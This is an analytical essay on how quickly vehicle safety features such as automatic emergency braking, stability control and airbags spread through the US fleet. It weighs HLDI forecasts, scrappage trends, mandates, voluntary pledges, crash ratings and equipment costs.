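HLDI's 2017 forecast that AEB would go from about 1% of the fleet in 2016 to 5% in 2021 was too low by a factor of more than three. New vehicles make up 5% to 6% of the fleet each year, so the forecast implied that an average of around 15% of new vehicles sold over those five years would have AEB. Carmakers' data show 25% in model year 2017 and 80% in 2021, with an average of 54%. At that average, five years of turnover adds about 15 percentage points, which accounts for most of the actual rise. HLDI had turnover about right but did not anticipate how early carmakers would fit AEB.

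This is odd, because HLDI knew about the carmakers' pledge to fit AEB by 2022 and included it in the long-range projection. Carmakers didn't wait for the deadline, and the projected curve for the years before it may still have reflected the slow start.

By 2019 more data were available and the error was smaller. In 2020, HLDI expected AEB on 25% to 30% of vehicles in 2024, and the 32.4% in Moore's 2025 presentation is just above that range. Later forecasts are 43% for 2026, 47% for 2027 (from the 2023 edition), 51% for 2028 and 55% for 2029. They rise by exactly four points a year, and there is little room for large errors now that nearly every new vehicle has AEB.

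Some of the change in the "observed" figures comes from re-estimation. HLDI estimated that 27% of vehicles had rear parking sensors in 2019 and 41% in 2021. Even if every new vehicle had them and no scrapped vehicle did, two years of sales could add only about 11 points, so at least part of the 14-point increase must come from revised estimates of how many buyers chose the option.

These uncertainties carry over into forecasts of lives saved. A 2023 study by Naumann and colleagues for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, as summarised by the National Safety Council, models the adoption and effectiveness of driver assistance. Its most likely estimate is 249,400 deaths prevented in the United States from 2021 to 2050, with 152,100 in the pessimistic scenario and 298,300 in the optimistic one.

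### Why the ESC date slipped

The pandemic came too late to explain four years of the five-year delay in the ESC date. The date had already moved from 2029 to 2032 by the 2015 edition. In the 2020 edition, HLDI's main scenario used registrations only up to 2019 and gave 2033.

HLDI's recession scenario gives a rough idea of how much a slump in sales can delay a technology's spread through the fleet. Modeled on the 2007–09 recession and recovery, it had new registrations falling 8% in 2020 and 42% in 2021, then rising 20% in 2022. That would leave 2021 registrations at little more than half the 2019 level, yet it delayed ESC's projected date by only two years. Actual registrations fell 22% in 2020, rose 23% in 2021, and were roughly a tenth below the 2019 level by 2023. HLDI treated 2020 as exceptional and left it out of its trend.

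The assumption about future sales seems to matter. In the five editions that assume growth and report ESC, slower assumed growth gives a later date: 2032 with growth of 2.0%, 2033 with 1.2%, 2034 with 0.7%, and 2035 with 0.5% or 0.2%. More new cars make old ones a smaller share of the fleet. HLDI changed other inputs at the same time, so this pattern is only suggestive. Its lower growth rates look sensible in hindsight, since Mobility Global's *U.S. vehicle sales unlikely to regain pre-pandemic levels this decade* (2026) forecasts 16.1 million sales in 2026.

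Slower scrappage is the best explanation for the rest. In 2012, HLDI assumed that cars would be scrapped at past rates, but scrappage slowed. Aftermarket Matters' *Low vehicle scrappage rates to fuel aftermarket growth* (2026) reports an estimate by the research firm Lang Marketing that scrappage rates averaged about a fifth lower between 2015 and 2025 than in the previous 15 years, which kept about 22 million extra vehicles on the road. That is over 7% of today's fleet. Most of those vehicles are old, and many must lack ESC, which makes it much harder to reach a target that allows only 5% of vehicles to be without it.

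In the toy model, cutting the scrappage rate by a fifth eventually makes cars last a quarter longer. Raising their lifespan from 20 years to 25 adds 4.3 years to the lag for ESC. The match with HLDI's five-year slip is partly luck, since the slowdown came gradually, but the estimated effect is about the right size.

Since 2015, HLDI has allowed for slowing attrition by assuming that the rate will keep falling by a fraction of a percent a year, as it has in the past. It also tested other rates and found that small changes made little difference to its results, but that finding does not cover a change as large as a fifth.

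### Cars keep getting older

S&P Global Mobility put the average age of the US fleet at 12.8 years in 2025, up two months from the year before and the second such rise in a row. The fleet aged even though new registrations passed 16 million in 2024 for the first time since 2019. In September 2026, Herald Economy's *“새차 너무 비싸”…차 한번 사면 13년씩 타는 미국인들* (2026), a Korean-language article about Americans keeping their cars for longer, reported that the average had reached 13 years for the first time. In the toy model, an average age of 13 years implies a car life of 26 years and adds about 0.9 years to the lag for ESC.

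According to the article, the cause is the high price of new cars and the cost of financing them. Rubin (2026), in *The average cost for a new vehicle in the U.S.*, reports a record average price of more than $51,000 and says that some buyers are taking out longer loans. If prices are the cause, safety equipment slightly delays its own spread, because it adds to the price of the new cars that have to replace the old ones.

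HLDI found in 2014 that vehicles with ESC last longer in the fleet than vehicles without it, and in 2019 it found the same for Honda and Subaru vehicles with effective crash avoidance systems, presumably because they crash less. HLDI notes that this could slow turnover, but it leaves the effect out of its projections because it found that small changes in attrition barely affect them.

If cars with a safety feature last longer, it is not clear that this would delay the date when 95% of the fleet has the feature. That date depends mainly on how long the cars without it last. In the toy model, if cars with electronic stability control (ESC) last 27 years and cars without it still last 25, the number of cars without ESC doesn't change but the fleet grows slightly, so ESC would reach 95% a little sooner. Longer-lived ESC cars would instead slow the spread of later features, because a car that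 survives to 2035 thanks to ESC may well lack automatic emergency braking.

Turnover also varies a lot between countries, so American lags don't apply everywhere. Carscoops' *The Average Chinese Car Is Under 7 Years Old* (2026) compares China's fleet with an American average age of nearly 13 years. For a ten-year roll-out, the formula gives a lag of 30 years if cars last 25 years and about 20 years if they last 14, the lifespan implied by an average age of 7 in the toy model. The Chinese figure probably overstates the difference in how long cars last, because a fleet that has grown quickly is young even if nobody scraps a car early.

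### The model assumes every feature wins

A probit curve that is rising must end at 100%. HLDI lists this as a limitation, since no feature has got there yet, and treats 95% as the real target. (The 2012 and 2015 editions state that there is reason to believe the model does not adequately describe the future. By 2020 the sentence says there is *no* reason to believe so, which is presumably what HLDI meant all along.)

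The missing few percent matter little for ESC or rear cameras, which the law requires, but the assumption is a much more serious problem for a feature whose sales could stop growing. In 2015, HLDI projected that curve-adaptive headlights would reach 95% of vehicles in 2045. Carmakers began dropping them as standard equipment around 2015, and by 2017 the projected date had moved past 2050. The model could not project that a feature would never reach 95%, so HLDI had to state that possibility in the text.

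The same goes for any curve fitted to a technology's early growth with the ceiling fixed in advance. Self-fastening seat belts were spreading quickly through new American cars around 1990, shortly before carmakers dropped them. If HLDI had run its regression on them then, it would have predicted a year by which 95% of cars would have them.

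## Policy comparisons: mandates, safety ratings and voluntary pledges

HLDI assumes in its projections that a mandate puts a feature on every new vehicle from a given year. In practice, when a rule arrives, some carmakers have already started fitting the feature and others are about to. The effect of the rule is the difference between what carmakers did and what they would have done without it, and nobody can observe the latter. For most American safety features the effect looks fairly small and falls mostly on the last models to get the feature. The airbag is the most likely exception.

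### How far features had spread before their rules

*Installation Patterns for Emerging Safety Technologies 2000-2015* (Balavich, Gregory and colleagues, 2017), a survey by engineers at the consultancy Exponent, records whether each safety feature was standard, optional or unavailable on the models sold in the United States each year. NHTSA later required three of the features, including the rollover curtain, a side airbag that also inflates when a car rolls over and keeps people from being thrown out of the windows.

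| Feature | Final rule | Phase-in | Models offering it around the start of the phase-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESC | April 2007 | September 2008 to September 2011 | Almost 90% (2009 models) |
| Rollover curtains | January 2011 | September 2013 to September 2017 | About 50% (2014 models) |
| Rear cameras | April 2014 | May 2016 to May 2018 | About 80% (2015 models) |

On these numbers, ESC had mostly spread before the rule's phase-in began, but measuring at that point can miss carmakers' earlier responses to the proposal. HLDI counted ESC as standard or optional on only 37% of vehicle series in the 2004 model year. NHTSA proposed its rule in 2006, so some of the climb to 90% could be a response to it. Carmakers had even longer to prepare for cameras, since Congress ordered a rule on rear visibility in 2008.

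The survey also counts models instead of cars sold, and treats optional features the same as standard ones. Most of the 2015 models with a camera offered it only as an option. Many buyers decline an optional camera, so fewer than 80% of new vehicles probably had cameras that year. That left more vehicles for the rule to affect than the survey suggests.

The rollover curtain rule was the least like a ratification of what carmakers were already doing. Half the models still lacked curtains when the phase-in began, and carmakers had designed the early ones before NHTSA's test existed, so some of those must have needed changes too.

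### Required features spread faster, but perhaps not because of the rule

Zoepf and Heywood (2012), in *Characterizations of Deployment Rates in Automotive Technology*, fitted S-curves to many car features and found that legally required safety features and emissions controls spread faster than optional features. But they found no clear causal link between requiring a feature early and its fast growth. Zoepf (2011), in the MIT master's thesis *Automotive features*, had already concluded that it was "not clear that regulations push technology deployment rates higher".

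A likely reason is that NHTSA tends to require equipment that crash data already show to be effective and that carmakers can fit at a tolerable cost. Equipment like that would probably spread faster than heated seats even if NHTSA did nothing.

Zoepf and Heywood also measured development time, the number of years from a feature's introduction to its fastest growth. It had been falling exponentially and stood at about ten years when they wrote. AEB took longer, as its largest jump in the carmakers' own data came 13 years after it went on sale.

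Individual carmakers can adopt a technology much faster than the industry does. Variable valve timing, which adjusts when an engine's valves open, took a little over 20 years to reach 80% of new vehicles. Each of the seven largest manufacturers raised its share by roughly 70 percentage points or more within some five-year period, but the industry's share never rose by more than 40 points in five years. These figures come from records that carmakers file with the federal government. The industry was slower because the manufacturers started at different times.

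A mandate could shorten an industry's roll-out by making the last carmakers start sooner, even if none of them converts its range faster. Suppose each carmaker needs five years to convert its range and the last starts 15 years after the first, so the industry takes 20 years. A deadline that makes the last carmaker start seven years sooner cuts the roll-out to 13 years. If cars last 25 years, the turnover formula then implies that 95% of the fleet has the technology about 5.6 years earlier. That is close to the six years that HLDI's simulation gave for a front crash prevention mandate.

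The engine records cover only technologies that succeeded. They show that a carmaker can adopt a technology in about five years once it has decided to, but not how often carmakers decide against it.

### Why American rules follow the market

*From Command and Control to Collaboration and Deference*, a 2017 article by Mashaw and Harfst in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, describes the legal history behind NHTSA's habit of requiring technology that already sells. From 1966 the agency's job was to force new technology on an industry that believed safety did not sell. Carmakers challenged its rules in court before anyone had tried to comply with them, and they often won. By the mid-1980s NHTSA had largely given up writing rules and turned to recalls. When it went back to rulemaking around 2000, it mostly required technologies that carmakers were already installing or planning to install.

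Some mandates can add very little to adoption because most cars already have the technology. In August 2006 carmakers voluntarily agreed with NHTSA to fit a brake interlock, which stops a driver from shifting out of park without pressing the brake. Congress made this law in a 2008 act. Four in five cars already had the interlock by then, and Congress expected 98% to have it before the requirement took effect in 2010.

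Mashaw and Harfst also help explain why ABS never got its own mandate for cars. In 1991 Congress told NHTSA only to consider one, and to take into account any system a manufacturer had already adopted.

The law makes it easier for NHTSA to mandate equipment that is already on the road. A standard must be practicable, and its tests must be objective and repeatable, which is hard to show for equipment that nobody has driven. For its ESC rule, NHTSA estimated the benefit from the crash records of vehicles that already had ESC and published a draft of the study in support of the proposal. It could do this only because carmakers had already sold many vehicles with ESC.

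James Owens, a former deputy administrator of NHTSA, defended the sequence on safety as well as legal grounds. He wrote that the agency had lacked important information about early airbags when it required them, and that many people, especially women, died or suffered serious injuries because they sat too close to the steering wheel. He argued that rules must wait until a technology is mature.

Mashaw and Harfst think many of the required features might have reached nearly every car without a mandate, though this is a judgement they have no way to measure. But they also think that deferring to the industry's timetable may well have led to more deaths, and they cite the airbag as evidence.

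### The airbag dispute

The airbag is the only feature in the record for which regulators tried to lead the market by many years. The rule initially required "passive" protection, which works without any action by the occupant, and did not name airbags.

| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 1969 | The Department of Transportation first proposes passive protection |
| 1972 | NHTSA sets a deadline of August 1975 for all new cars |
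| 1976 | After a postponement, Transportation Secretary William Coleman suspends the requirement |
| 1977 | His successor, Brock Adams, restores it for large cars from model year 1982 and all cars by 1984 |
| 1981 | NHTSA, under the Reagan administration, delays the rule and then rescinds it |
| 1983 | The Supreme Court finds the rescission arbitrary |
| 1984 | Transportation Secretary Elizabeth Dole issues a new rule, phased in over model years 1987 to 1990 |
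| 1991 | Congress requires airbags by name: 95% of cars in model year 1997, 80% of light trucks in 1998, and all new vehicles after that |

Every new light truck had to have airbags from the 1999 model year, 30 years after the mandate was proposed. Airbags took about as long to spread from first sale to nearly the whole fleet.

The 1983 case, *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm*, concerned a rule that carmakers could meet without installing airbags. When Adams restored the rule, NHTSA expected airbags in about 60% of new cars. By 1981 carmakers planned to use automatic seat belts in about 99%, and owners could detach many of those belts. NHTSA concluded that the rule would no longer do much good and dropped it. The justices agreed unanimously that the agency should at least have considered requiring airbags only.

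The case for mandates rests on airbag adoption before and after the 1984 rule. General Motors showed in the mid-1970s that carmakers could build and sell airbags, but for the next decade nobody offered them. By 1990, the first model year in which every new car needed automatic protection, 26% of new cars had an airbag, and by 1995 practically all did. If the 1972 deadline had held, new cars could have had automatic protection two decades before airbags became universal.

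By contrast, the 1984 rule kept the loophole. Roughly three-quarters of new cars in 1990 must have met it with automatic belts. The share with airbags then almost quadrupled in five years, while automatic belts were still legal. Congress did not close the loophole until December 1991, and Mashaw and Harfst report that the industry was already planning airbags for both front seats in 90% of cars by model year 1995. So the rule seems to have forced carmakers to choose between two kinds of equipment, and most chose the more expensive one before the law required it.

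ABS had no mandate, but its history resembles the airbag's. The first attempts at both failed in the 1970s, and both features returned within a year or so of each other. This suggests that a shared cause, perhaps cheaper electronics, contributed to the airbag's return along with the rule.

The strongest evidence that the mandate sped up airbag adoption comes from light trucks and vans. In 1992, new ones were only about a quarter as likely as new cars to have an airbag. Carmakers already planned to put airbags in cars sooner than the law required, so the legal deadline made a good deal more difference for trucks.

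### Ratings and the Swedish campaign

Instead of writing a rule, a regulator can try to change what buyers ask for. NHTSA gives new cars star ratings, and the IIHS grades them in crash tests. In 2019, the IIHS reported an HLDI comparison of how quickly vehicles improved on two of its tests. The 1995 test runs 40% of a car's front into a barrier at 40 mph, and the share of tested vehicles rated "good" rose by an average of two percentage points a year. The 2012 test uses only 25% of the front, on the driver's side, and the share rose by six points a year. Matt Moore of HLDI attributed the faster rise to the growing marketing value of ratings.

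That may well be right, but the comparison doesn't isolate that effect. Carmakers in 2012 had better simulation software and two more decades of practice. The two-point average may also include years when nearly every tested car was already rated good, leaving little room for improvement. The IIHS is also assessing the influence of its own product.

Ratings influence the design of new cars, so their effect on the fleet, like that of other policies, is limited by how quickly older cars are replaced. Twenty-three years after the older test began, 64% of registered vehicles had a good rating in it. Six years after the newer test began, 14% had a good rating in that one. Ratings can also discourage carmakers from adopting a feature. Adoption of curve-adaptive headlights may have stalled partly because ordinary LED headlights earned top grades.

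Sweden is the strongest example of fast adoption without a mandate. In mid-2003, when about 15% of new cars there had ESC, the government, public agencies, insurers and the car trade began a joint campaign to promote it. The share passed 90% in 48 months and reached about 98% by late 2008, three years before the EU's first ESC deadline.

The general spread of ESC is unlikely to explain all of that, because other European countries did not see the same thing. The *ESC Fitment Survey 2008* (2008) by Euro NCAP, the European crash-testing programme, found "huge differences" in how widely carmakers offered ESC across the EU. The same companies sold cars in all of these countries, so local conditions clearly mattered.

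Still, the campaign may have been easier in Sweden than it would have been elsewhere. Volvo and Saab had a large part of the market, and neither made the cheapest small cars, which tend to get new equipment last. The people who reported the results were also close to the campaign. *How dreams can become reality* (Lindberg, 2017) describes them as members of the small group at the Swedish road administration and the insurer Folksam that developed Vision Zero, the country's policy of eliminating road deaths. This is a reason to be careful about the explanation, though it doesn't cast much doubt on the sales figures.

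The EU rule reached the rest of the continent more slowly. According to SWOV, the Dutch road safety research institute, it applied to new models from November 2011 and to every new vehicle from November 2014. A later SWOV fact sheet gives an estimate of 57% for the share of Dutch cars with ESC in 2020, six years after the rule began to cover every new vehicle. The US rule took full effect in September 2011, and HLDI's counts imply that about 60% of vehicles there had ESC available six years later. The two estimates were made in different ways, but they suggest that once every new car has a feature, fleet turnover spreads it at much the same pace in both places.

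Rules may matter more outside rich countries, because carmakers don't automatically bring proven equipment they already build for one market to another. Global NCAP's *Costs and Benefits of ESC in Selected G20 Countries* estimated that, on current trends, the world would miss the target of having electronic stability control (ESC) on all vehicles by 2030, and recommended ESC rules across the G20.

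### The AEB pledge

The IIHS and NHTSA brokered the 2016 pledge by 20 carmakers to fit AEB to at least 95% of their vehicles. The target applied to vehicles up to 8,500 pounds from the production year that began in September 2022, and to those up to 10,000 pounds from September 2025. All 20 carmakers met it. Ford, General Motors, Mercedes-Benz and Nissan met the target for heavier vehicles early, and the IIHS reports that Stellantis met it in the last year allowed, with AEB on all its heavier vehicles.

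The pledge set a low performance standard. An automatic emergency braking (AEB) system qualified if it slowed the car by at least 10 mph in one of two tests, run at 12 and 25 mph, or by at least 5 mph in both. The pledge also set no separate target for heavier pickups and vans, so a carmaker could leave AEB off many of them as long as 95% of its whole range up to 10,000 pounds had it.

In a 2019 article, the IIHS noted that rear cameras and AEB had been spreading even faster since the camera mandate and the AEB pledge were announced. On its own, this before-and-after comparison is weak evidence that the policies sped up adoption. Any feature on an S-curve gains more percentage points each year as it approaches the middle, with or without a policy, and most of the other features HLDI tracked were also speeding up.

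To allow for the curve, one can track the ratio of new vehicles with AEB to those without, which grows by a constant factor each year under the Fisher-Pry rule. In the carmakers' own data, the ratio grew by a factor of about 2.4 between model years 2015 and 2016, too early for the pledge to have done much. It grew by a factor of 3.4 the next year and about 1.9 in each of the three years after that. The growth factor had fallen to 1.4 by 2022, then rose to 2.8 in 2023, the first model year in which the pledge fell due.

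These figures are weak evidence because they include only one year from before the pledge and are rounded to whole percentages. They are consistent with AEB adoption already rising steeply in 2016 and the deadline mattering most for the slowest carmakers. The 2017 jump is also hard to attribute to the pledge alone, since carmakers settle most of a new model's equipment well before it goes on sale.

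A comparison with blind spot warning, which had no pledge, is more favourable to the AEB pledge. Blind spot warning was well ahead of AEB on new vehicles in 2015 and well behind it by 2023. The same carmakers sold both features in the same years, so general improvements in sensors or changes in the economy can't easily explain the difference. But AEB also had better evidence that it prevented crashes, and the IIHS was grading cars on it. The pledge took its braking standard from an existing IIHS rating, so the effects of the pledge and the rating are hard to separate.

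A before-and-after comparison can rule out a policy as the cause of anything that happened before anyone expected the policy. It can also set an upper limit on the policy's effect. If 90% of models offered ESC when compliance began, the requirement can have added at most 10 percentage points from then on, whatever effect its announcement had earlier. Estimating the effect more precisely requires a comparison group that the policy did not cover, such as another feature, a class of vehicle or a neighbouring country.

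### A rule that asks for more than the market offers

NHTSA's AEB rule, FMVSS 127, breaks the pattern that Mashaw and Harfst described. Nearly all new cars have some form of AEB, but many of them can't meet the rule's standard. According to a law firm's account, *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026), a car must avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 62 mph, brake automatically at up to 90 mph when a collision with a vehicle is imminent, and detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness. NHTSA estimates that the rule would prevent at least 360 deaths and over 24,000 injuries each year.

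Congress ordered the automatic emergency braking (AEB) rule in 2021, and NHTSA issued it in spring 2024 with a deadline of September 2029. Carmakers asked for changes, and in November 2024 the agency granted a few but left the rule largely as it was. On January 17, 2025, three days before the change of administration, the industry's lobby, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, sued in the federal appeals court in Washington. In its press release, *Automakers Seek Repeal of Biden Department of Transportation’s Flawed Automatic Emergency Braking* (2025), the group called AEB "a game-changing safety technology" and cited the voluntary commitment. It objected to the standard, which it described as "practically impossible with available technology", according to Insurance Journal's *Trump Administration Reviewing US Automatic Emergency Braking Rule* (2025).

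The court has had the case on hold since February 2025, at the new administration's request. On November 24, 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the deadline from 2029 to September 2031, and from 2030 to 2032 for small manufacturers. Its preliminary tests of 2025 models found that current systems struggle to avoid contact consistently at high speed and in low light. The public has 60 days from publication in the Federal Register to comment, and the 2029 deadline stands until NHTSA adopts the change. *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) quotes the campaign group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, which called the proposal "an unnecessary delay". The group found it especially odd while the same department was trying to speed up the arrival of driverless cars, which also depend on automatic braking.

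So far the rule has gone as Mashaw and Harfst would have expected of a technology-forcing rule, with a lawsuit before anyone had to comply and then a retreat on the compliance date. It is too early to tell whether it has changed what carmakers are building. If their 2031 systems are much better than their 2025 ones, it will be hard to tell how much of the improvement is due to the rule and how much to the IIHS, which introduced a tougher test in 2024, with higher speeds and with motorcycles and semitrailers as targets. The institute says carmakers have responded to that test.

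The EU required less than the United States, but sooner. Its General Safety Regulation of 2019 required AEB that responds to other vehicles on new models from July 2022 and on every new car from July 2024. Braking for pedestrians and cyclists followed two years later in each case. The technical standard covers speeds up to 60 km/h (about 37 mph), far below the American top speed. A law in Europe and a pledge in the United States brought basic AEB to practically all new cars at about the same time. For equipment that carmakers were ready to fit, the choice between a law and a pledge seems to have made little difference to the date.

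A forecast of AEB adoption depends on which systems are counted. HLDI projects that 95% of American vehicles will have AEB in 2045, counting any system, including one that only just passes the pledge's 12 mph test. HLDI expects ESC and rear cameras to reach that level 22 or 23 years after the date of their mandates. If AEB that meets the federal standard becomes universal on new cars only in 2031, the same interval would put it on 95% of vehicles around 2053, or somewhat earlier if many cars meet the standard before they have to.

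## Cost and price studies: what cheaper equipment changed

Cheaper electronics may help explain why airbags and ABS both returned in the mid-1980s. Testing that idea depends on which price one measures. The making cost is the cost of building the feature and installing it in a car. The option price is what a buyer pays to add that feature alone. The bundle price is what a buyer pays for the package or trim level (a version of a model with a set list of equipment) that contains it. A feature can become much cheaper to make while its bundle price stays the same.

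### What the parts cost

The best evidence on manufacturing cost comes from teardowns. NHTSA's contractors disassemble a finished part, weigh its components, and estimate the cost of materials, labour and tooling. NHTSA then multiplies the total by 1.51 to cover the carmaker's fixed costs and the dealer's markup. *Cost and Weight Added by the FMVSS* (Simons 2024), a report for NHTSA on the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, converts these estimates to 2019 dollars. They approximate what a feature adds to the price of a car, but dealers may have charged a different amount.

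| Model year | Cost of a driver airbag | Weight | New cars with a driver airbag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1987 | $529 | 25.9 lb | 1% |
| 1992–96 | $394 | 13.5 lb | 51% rising to almost 100% |
| 2007 | $197 | 4.0 lb | 100% |

The 1987 figure comes from only two cars, a Ford Tempo and a Mercedes 190. NHTSA also counts most of the shared parts, such as the crash sensors, in the cost of the driver's side. The combined cost of the driver and passenger airbags fell less steeply, from $550 in 1992–96 to $389 in 2007, partly because carmakers had added sensors that switch off the passenger bag for a child. Simons thinks looser crash tests with unbelted dummies may explain some of the fall, but he could not measure how much.

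### The learning curve

Manufacturers usually get better at making a product as they make more of it. On a learning curve, the cost per unit falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative output doubles. If a part cost C₁ after n₁ units, its cost after n units is C₁ × (n/n₁)^log₂(p), where p is the fraction of the cost that remains after a doubling. For p = 0.93, the exponent is about −0.105.

Simons estimated the reduction per doubling at 13% for ABS, 9% for adjustable head restraints, 7% for driver airbags, 5% for dual brake cylinders and 4% for lap and shoulder belts. He used 7% for most other equipment.

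If cost falls 7% with each doubling of cumulative output, halving it takes between nine and ten doublings, or about 750 times the initial output. Early doublings come quickly, because a feature on a few thousand luxury cars can soon be on tens of thousands, but later ones take years, because Americans buy only about 16 million new vehicles a year.

The airbag's cost fell less smoothly. A rough count from Simons's sales and installation figures suggests that cumulative output doubled about seven times between 1987 and 1994, while the cost of a driver airbag fell by a quarter. Output doubled only about three more times by 2007, but the cost halved over that period. A 7% saving per doubling would have cut the cost by only a fifth over three doublings. Most of the later saving probably came from redesign, since the system's weight fell by more than two-thirds in those years.

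The cost evidence for ESC is weaker. NHTSA's contractors estimated its cost once, on cars from around the 2005 model year, at $143 on top of the ABS hardware it needs. Simons's figures of $268 for 1998 and $103 for 2019 come from applying the 7% curve to that one observation. Because the curve has a falling cost built in, these figures aren't evidence that ESC became cheaper.

### The airbag spread before most of the price fall

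Roughly 60% of the fall in airbag cost between 1987 and 2007 came after 1995, by which time practically every new car had a driver airbag. In 1995 the cost was still about three-quarters of its 1987 level. The share of new cars with a driver airbag had jumped from 3% to 26% between the 1989 and 1990 model years, as the 1984 rule took full effect.

The rule and the higher volume therefore came before most of the saving. Adoption can also lower prices, so falling AI prices are not necessarily the cause of AI adoption. However, NHTSA has no teardown from between 1987 and 1992, so the cost might have dropped sharply just before the 1990 jump. It could not have dropped much below the 1992–96 figure unless it then rose again.

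Carmakers also choose equipment years in advance, so expected costs matter as well as current ones. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reported in the early 1990s that NHTSA put the consumer cost of a driver airbag at $220, while the industry put it at about $600. GAO traced such gaps to different assumptions about production volume, markups and component costs, and to uncertainty about the final design. In dollars of the time, the teardown figures are roughly $240 to $270, much closer to NHTSA's estimate. The industry had a reason to estimate high while it was arguing against rules, so carmakers may have privately expected to spend less than $600.

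If cost set the pace, cheaper features should have spread faster. The table sets Simons's costs for a 2019 car beside HLDI's lags.

| Feature | Cost in a 2019 car | Lag to 95% of vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| ABS | $402 | 30 years |
| Frontal airbags (both) | $365 | 32 years (driver's side) |
| Rear camera | $123 | 38 years |
| ESC, excluding ABS | $103 | 39 years |

The two expensive features have the shorter lags, but this doesn't mean that a high cost speeds adoption. Cars now last longer, which lengthens the lags for newer features, and the camera figure counts only vehicles that have a camera. ESC also cost far more than $103 for a carmaker whose model lacked ABS. Still, there is no sign in this comparison that production cost determines how long a feature takes to reach nearly every vehicle.

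Cars and light trucks (pickups, vans and SUVs) offer another test, because the equipment costs about the same in both. In the 2007 model year, the last before NHTSA's proposed ESC rule could have had much effect, 49% of new light trucks had ESC, compared with 20% of new cars. In the early 1990s, airbags were much more common in cars than in trucks, although a truck's driver airbag cost slightly less in the mid-1990s teardowns. The timing of the rules explains some of that gap. Carmakers may have put ESC in trucks first because trucks sell for more and roll over more easily.

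### What buyers would pay for an airbag

Buyers' willingness to pay for a feature, meaning the most they would give for it, can rise while the feature's cost hardly changes. Mannering and Winston (1995) concluded in *Automobile Air Bags in the 1990s* that carmakers offered airbags because buyers would pay for them. Buyers became willing to pay more as they learned from the media and friends how airbags had performed in real crashes. Mannering and Winston judged that the airbag market had generally worked efficiently.

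This account fits the large change in demand since General Motors' poor airbag sales in the 1970s. It also helps explain why carmakers chose airbags over the cheaper automatic belts that the 1984 rule allowed.

This is weaker evidence that airbags would have spread without the rule. In the early 1990s carmakers had to fit either airbags or automatic belts, so some buyers may have wanted airbags because they disliked automatic belts. The rule also put airbags on the road sooner. Mannering and Winston found that friends' experience with airbags was important to buyers, and buyers could hear about it only once enough friends had them. Buyers probably rely more on other people's experience for a feature that works out of sight and only in a crash than for one they use every day.

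### Paying for the trim level

For driver assistance, the bundle price is often the one that matters. *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems in Top-Selling Vehicles in the United States* (Goddard, McDonald and colleagues, 2022) lists the equipment on 290 combinations of model and trim from the 2021 model year, covering the five best-selling models of each of ten large carmakers. Automatic emergency braking was present on 70% of the combinations, forward collision warning on 77% and blind spot detection on 78%.

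All three features were significantly more likely on higher trims. Trim packages that included at least one of them cost between $750 and $2,295. For every body type, versions with a feature had higher list prices than versions without it. American pickups had the lowest rate of AEB, at about six in ten combinations, while all 20 pickup combinations from foreign brands had it.

These list prices can't show what AEB itself cost a buyer. A more expensive trim may also have a bigger engine and better seats, and Goddard and colleagues could not find consistent data on the price gap between trims. They also counted each combination once, regardless of how many cars were sold. In the carmakers' own data, 80% of vehicles from that model year had AEB, so buyers got it somewhat more often than a count of trims suggests. Simons left driver assistance out of his totals because no federal standard covered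 it when he set his cut-off, so his work can't show how much of the price of a $2,000 package covered the cost of the sensors.

Buyers of a model's cheaper trims can wait years for driver assistance. *AI at the Wheel* (Maheshri, Winston and Wu, 2026) matched equipment by trim to every vehicle registered in Texas. The Acura MDX, a mid-sized SUV, got driver assistance on its top trim in the 2015 model year and on its middle trim in 2018. Its lowest trim still had none in 2019.

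To measure the effect of driver assistance on crashes, Maheshri and colleagues had to assume that drivers did not choose higher trims solely to get it. They point out that trims differ in dozens of features, many related to comfort and looks, and they found no sign in household data that driver assistance changed the type of person who bought a higher trim. If they are right, sales of those trims are a poor guide to how much people value AEB, because some owners got it when they wanted leather seats and others went without it to avoid paying for the leather.

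The National Consumers League objects in its campaign sheet *Safety Is Not for Sale* that carmakers package safety systems with moonroofs, leather upholstery and heated seats. It asks Congress to make sellers offer each optional safety system separately and on every version of any model that has it. Separate sale would give each system its own price, which would make willingness to pay much easier to measure. The systems might not be cheap, since fitting sensors to a few cars at a time can cost more per car than fitting them to all.

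Price best explains the early part of a feature's spread, when it is an option that many buyers decline. Price also affects which buyers wait longest. It explains much less once carmakers make the feature standard and its spread depends mainly on how quickly older cars are replaced.

### The 2026 dispute over affordability

In January 2026 American politicians were arguing about whether safety rules had made new cars too expensive. The Senate Commerce Committee called carmakers to a hearing, since postponed, on how "mandated technologies" and climate rules had raised prices. TechSpot reported that the technologies included automatic emergency braking (AEB) and alerts for children left in the rear seat. Ted Cruz, the committee's chairman, said average prices had more than doubled in a decade and blamed "onerous government-mandated technologies" and environmental regulation, according to The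 Independent.

David Harkey, the president of the IIHS and HLDI, replied in *Sacrificing safety is not the way to make cars affordable* (2026). He agreed that an average new-vehicle price of $50,000 was a problem, but blamed size and convenience features. The 2026 Mazda 3, which has standard AEB and the institute's top award, starts at $24,550. Its most expensive trim costs $36,740, and the extra money buys horsepower, special wheels, a leather interior and a better sound system. According to the IIHS, more than a dozen winners of the 2026 award, which now requires standard front crash prevention, start at under $30,000.

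Harkey's examples show that a buyer can get good protection for about half the average price, but not how much the equipment adds to the price. The IIHS also has an interest in the answer because it promotes the features. Simons's figures are better evidence. Equipment linked to federal safety standards added $2,428 to the average 2019 car, about 9% of its price, and $2,269 to the average light truck, about 6%. Simons credits the rules with any increase in installation after NHTSA first proposed them, which probably overstates their effect. Even so, the rules account for only about two-thirds of the cost on cars and 60% on trucks.

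In explaining the recent rise in prices, the change in those costs matters more than their total. Between 2010 and 2019 they rose by about $160 per car and $80 per truck, after inflation. Light trucks meanwhile grew from 49% of new sales to 72%. The average truck cost about $11,800 more than the average car in 2019, so at that year's prices the shift alone would add roughly $2,700 to the average vehicle's price, and Harkey appears to be right about the effect of size.

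Cruz's side has a better case on what those totals omit. The totals exclude AEB and other driver assistance, changes to the car's frame for frontal crash tests, and repairs. But the federal AEB rule has not taken effect, so it can't explain past prices very well, though it may still add cost. The claim that prices doubled in a decade also looks overstated. The committee's own notice gives an average price of $24,296 for 2010, so if that figure is comparable with Harkey's, prices took about 15 years to double.

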